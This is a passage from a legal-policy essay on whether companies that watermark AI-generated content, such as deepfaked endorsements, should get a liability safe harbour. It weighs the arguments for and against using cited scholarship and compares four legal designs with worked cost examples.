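This approach would reward the operator for keeping records that lead to the seller, without requiring it to judge every request. It wouldn't reward the operator for using a watermark that names only the company.

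The legal scholar Mark Lemley has also proposed combining legal protection for intermediaries with record-keeping. In *Rationalizing Internet Safe Harbors* (2007), he calls for a single rule to replace the American patchwork, which protected intermediaries from some claims and not others. According to Perry and Zarsky, his system would require intermediaries to retain their customers' identities and disclose them when subpoenaed. A clear rule like this would let a company know its legal position before launching a product, whereas what a duty to take reasonable care requires often becomes clear only after a lawsuit.

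These proposals concern services that carry other people's words. Applying them to an AI generator requires further justification, because the generator may have produced the harmful part itself.

A safe harbour could also encourage companies to mark their output well. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, point out that a company that acts first can lose customers to rivals offering unmarked content. Protection from lawsuits would help compensate for that risk. The argument is weaker now that the EU, China and California have made marking compulsory, because a safe harbour would reward companies for doing what the law already requires. It is still a decent reason to reward extra measures, such as independent testing.

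Small developers have the most to gain. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that requiring businesses to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance can keep out those with few assets. The prospect of a large lawsuit could similarly keep out a start-up, which might find it easier to follow a checklist than to defend its judgement in court.

Compulsory insurance is a possible alternative to a safe harbour, but Shavell finds that it improves precautions only if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. Otherwise it weakens the incentive to take care. An insurer that can't test a company's watermark or filters would struggle to set the right premium.

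Developers of open-weight models are harder to fit into a safe harbour. One that required logs would exclude them, since they have none. One that required only a built-in watermark would include them, but users could switch the watermark off. Lichtman and Posner are also suspicious of defendants who attribute their lack of control to their own technical choices, and compare this to sticking one's head in the sand. An open developer can reply that it released the model so that others could study and adapt it, which may be a good reason to release a model but doesn't help the doctor find the seller.

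### The case against

The main objection to a safe harbour for marking is that a mark doesn't prevent the harm. The doctor needs the operator to refuse to imitate her without consent, and the safe harbour would give the operator no reason to do so. *Safe Harbors Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (Scott, 2012) similarly argues that American copyright safe harbours push services to remove material as soon as someone complains, but give them little motive to design their networks to reduce infringement. *Safe Harbors and the Evolution of Online Platform Markets* (Beard, Ford and Stern, 2018) presents an economic model in which very low liability promotes infringing platforms.

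A safe harbour could also leave victims unpaid. Perry and Zarsky acknowledge that a website could escape liability by naming a speaker who has no money. They consider this a minor problem, partly because readers don't find anonymous speakers very credible, so the harm is usually small enough for the speaker to pay for. That reasoning is weaker for deepfakes, which can seem as credible as the person they imitate. Perry and Zarsky would consider extending the website's liability where speakers normally can't pay for the harm, and fake endorsements may well be such a case.

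If the seller can't pay, either the operator or the doctor has to bear the loss. The operator might think it unfair to pay for the seller's lie after obeying every marking rule. But it chose to offer a service that can animate strangers' faces and earned money from it, while the doctor had no say in the matter.

#### Symbolic compliance

Companies might also meet the conditions on paper without achieving much. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but were vague about how to comply. Employers wrote policies, set up complaint procedures and opened equal opportunity offices. Some of these changed little, but judges increasingly accepted their existence as evidence of compliance without checking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped to define what the law required of them.

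Nemecek and colleagues think the same could happen with watermarking, because a company can announce a watermark, gain a reputation for responsibility and keep the details secret. The researchers had an open Google model write five texts with the public version of SynthID-Text. The detector recognised four of them, but none of the ten paraphrases and summaries that another model made from the five texts. Five texts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and one of the four barely passed. The researchers also note that the EU's AI Act and California's original marking law set no numerical standard for how well a mark must survive editing. A company with a weak watermark could therefore argue that it had done enough.

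The best reply is to make the safe harbour's conditions more demanding. Nemecek and colleagues propose a shared set of tests, independent audits and enforceable legal requirements. A safe harbour could depend on passing those tests. That would address much of Edelman's concern about vague rules, but not the doctor's objection.

American copyright law suggests that courts can look beyond a company's written policies to what it does. The internet provider Cox lost its safe harbour because it rarely took the final step of closing repeat infringers' accounts, according to AEI's *Supreme Court Questions Broadband Provider Liability for User Misconduct*, and a jury then awarded $1 billion against it. But it is much easier for a judge to check whether a company closed accounts than whether a secret watermark works.

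In 2026 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox anyway. Truth on the Market's *Decorative Safe Harbors* argues that the ruling may have made important safe harbours largely irrelevant by making some intermediaries much harder to sue. A company has little reason to meet a safe harbour's conditions if it would probably win without it. The decision concerned copyright and internet access, but the same reasoning applies to AI. A provenance safe harbour can encourage companies to mark their content well only if companies that fail to do so face a real risk of liability.

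#### Are watermarks suited to lawsuits at all?

Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, think watermarks are better for measuring how much synthetic material circulates on a platform than for proving where one item came from, as people expect them to, because a watermark is a statistical signal. They compare this to testing wastewater to track a disease across a community. For example, a music service could use watermarks to estimate what share of its uploads is AI-generated.

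If they are right, a safe harbour based on watermarks would make lawsuits depend on an unsuitable tool. Their argument seems too pessimistic about cases with other evidence, such as billing records. But it is a good reason not to let a company escape liability merely because it applied a watermark, when nobody knows how often the mark survives.

### Four designs

A legislature can give a company that marks its output well some legal protection short of full immunity. The table compares four ways to treat such a company.

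| Design | Harms it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | Intimate deepfakes, imitation of a face or voice, physical injury | Less certainty, especially for small developers |
| Partial mitigation | Breaches of marking rules, punished by fines | If applied to damages, it underpays victims and can discourage safeguards |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | Losses from failing to disclose that content is synthetic | Victims may lack the evidence to rebut it |
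| Safe harbour for deception claims, lost on knowledge of abuse | Financial deception by users who can be reached and can pay | Companies may avoid learning about abuse |

#### No shield

Without a legal shield, a company could still offer its marks as evidence, and the court would decide how much they mattered. This approach suits harms that don't depend on deception, because marking does little to reduce them.

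Liability needn't be strict. Spier and Van Loo argue that the fear of discouraging useful services should affect whether liability is strict or fault-based and how large damages are, but shouldn't rule out liability altogether.

Fault-based liability can work better than strict liability for small companies. Suppose a developer has $40,000, and a $5,000 safeguard would cut the chance of a $100,000 harm from 30% to 20%, reducing the expected harm by $10,000. Under strict liability, the developer can't pay more than the $40,000 it has, so the safeguard lowers its expected payment only from $12,000 to $8,000. It doesn't buy the safeguard, because the $4,000 saving is less than the $5,000 it costs. Under a fault rule, the developer owes nothing if it takes proper care, so it spends $5,000 to avoid an expected payment of $12,000.

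The advantage Shavell identified can disappear in practice. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a careless defendant may escape liability by showing that the harm would have happened anyway. The developer would then owe damages only for the extra 10% risk, or $4,000 on average, and would again skip the safeguard.

#### Partial mitigation

Mitigation lowers what a company pays but leaves it liable. In the example of the user with $20,000, suppose the operator was at fault for leaving out the $5,000 safeguard and must pay whatever the user can't. If every victim sued the operator and won, it would expect to pay $88,000. Halving that as a reward for marking would leave $44,000, which is still more than the safeguard costs, so the operator would still install it.

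But many victims don't sue, and others can't prove fault. If only one in ten succeeds, the operator expects to pay about $8,800, or $4,400 after the reduction, which is less than the cost of the safeguard. The doctor would also receive less, even though the mark hadn't reduced her loss. Reducing fines is easier to defend, because the money doesn't go to victims. The EU already lets authorities take the Code's measures into account when they set fines.

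#### A rebuttable presumption

Under a presumption, a court would assume that a company took reasonable care if its marks had passed an independent test, unless the victim showed otherwise. California considered a similar presumption for certified AI models but dropped it.

The presumption should cover only the risk that the test measures, so passing a watermark test could help the operator against a claim by the buyers but not against one by the doctor. A buyer could rebut the presumption only with the company's internal evidence, such as logs and test results, so the law would also have to require the company to disclose it.

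#### A limited safe harbour

The narrowest immunity would cover only claims by people who say the content misled them. It could protect the operator from the buyers' claims but not from the doctor's. A buyer injured after taking the pill in place of her medicine should also keep her claim, because physical injury can cost far more than the seller is able to pay.

A legislature could borrow from Perry and Zarsky and protect the operator only if its records identify a seller whom a court can reach, so that the buyers have somebody to sue. It should also require that the seller be able to pay, or that the operator carry insurance for whatever the seller can't pay. This would work reasonably well where the customers are businesses. It would give much less protection to a service that lets people sign up under false names, and none to an open-weight developer that has no records.

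The operator would lose the protection once it knew about abuse and failed to act. If the seller had made forty requests for fake medical endorsements and the operator had received complaints about them, it couldn't rely on its watermark for the next clip. Companies might stop looking for abuse to keep their protection. A court could reduce that risk by applying the negligence test to what the operator's records showed, and by refusing protection to any operator that had deliberately avoided keeping records.
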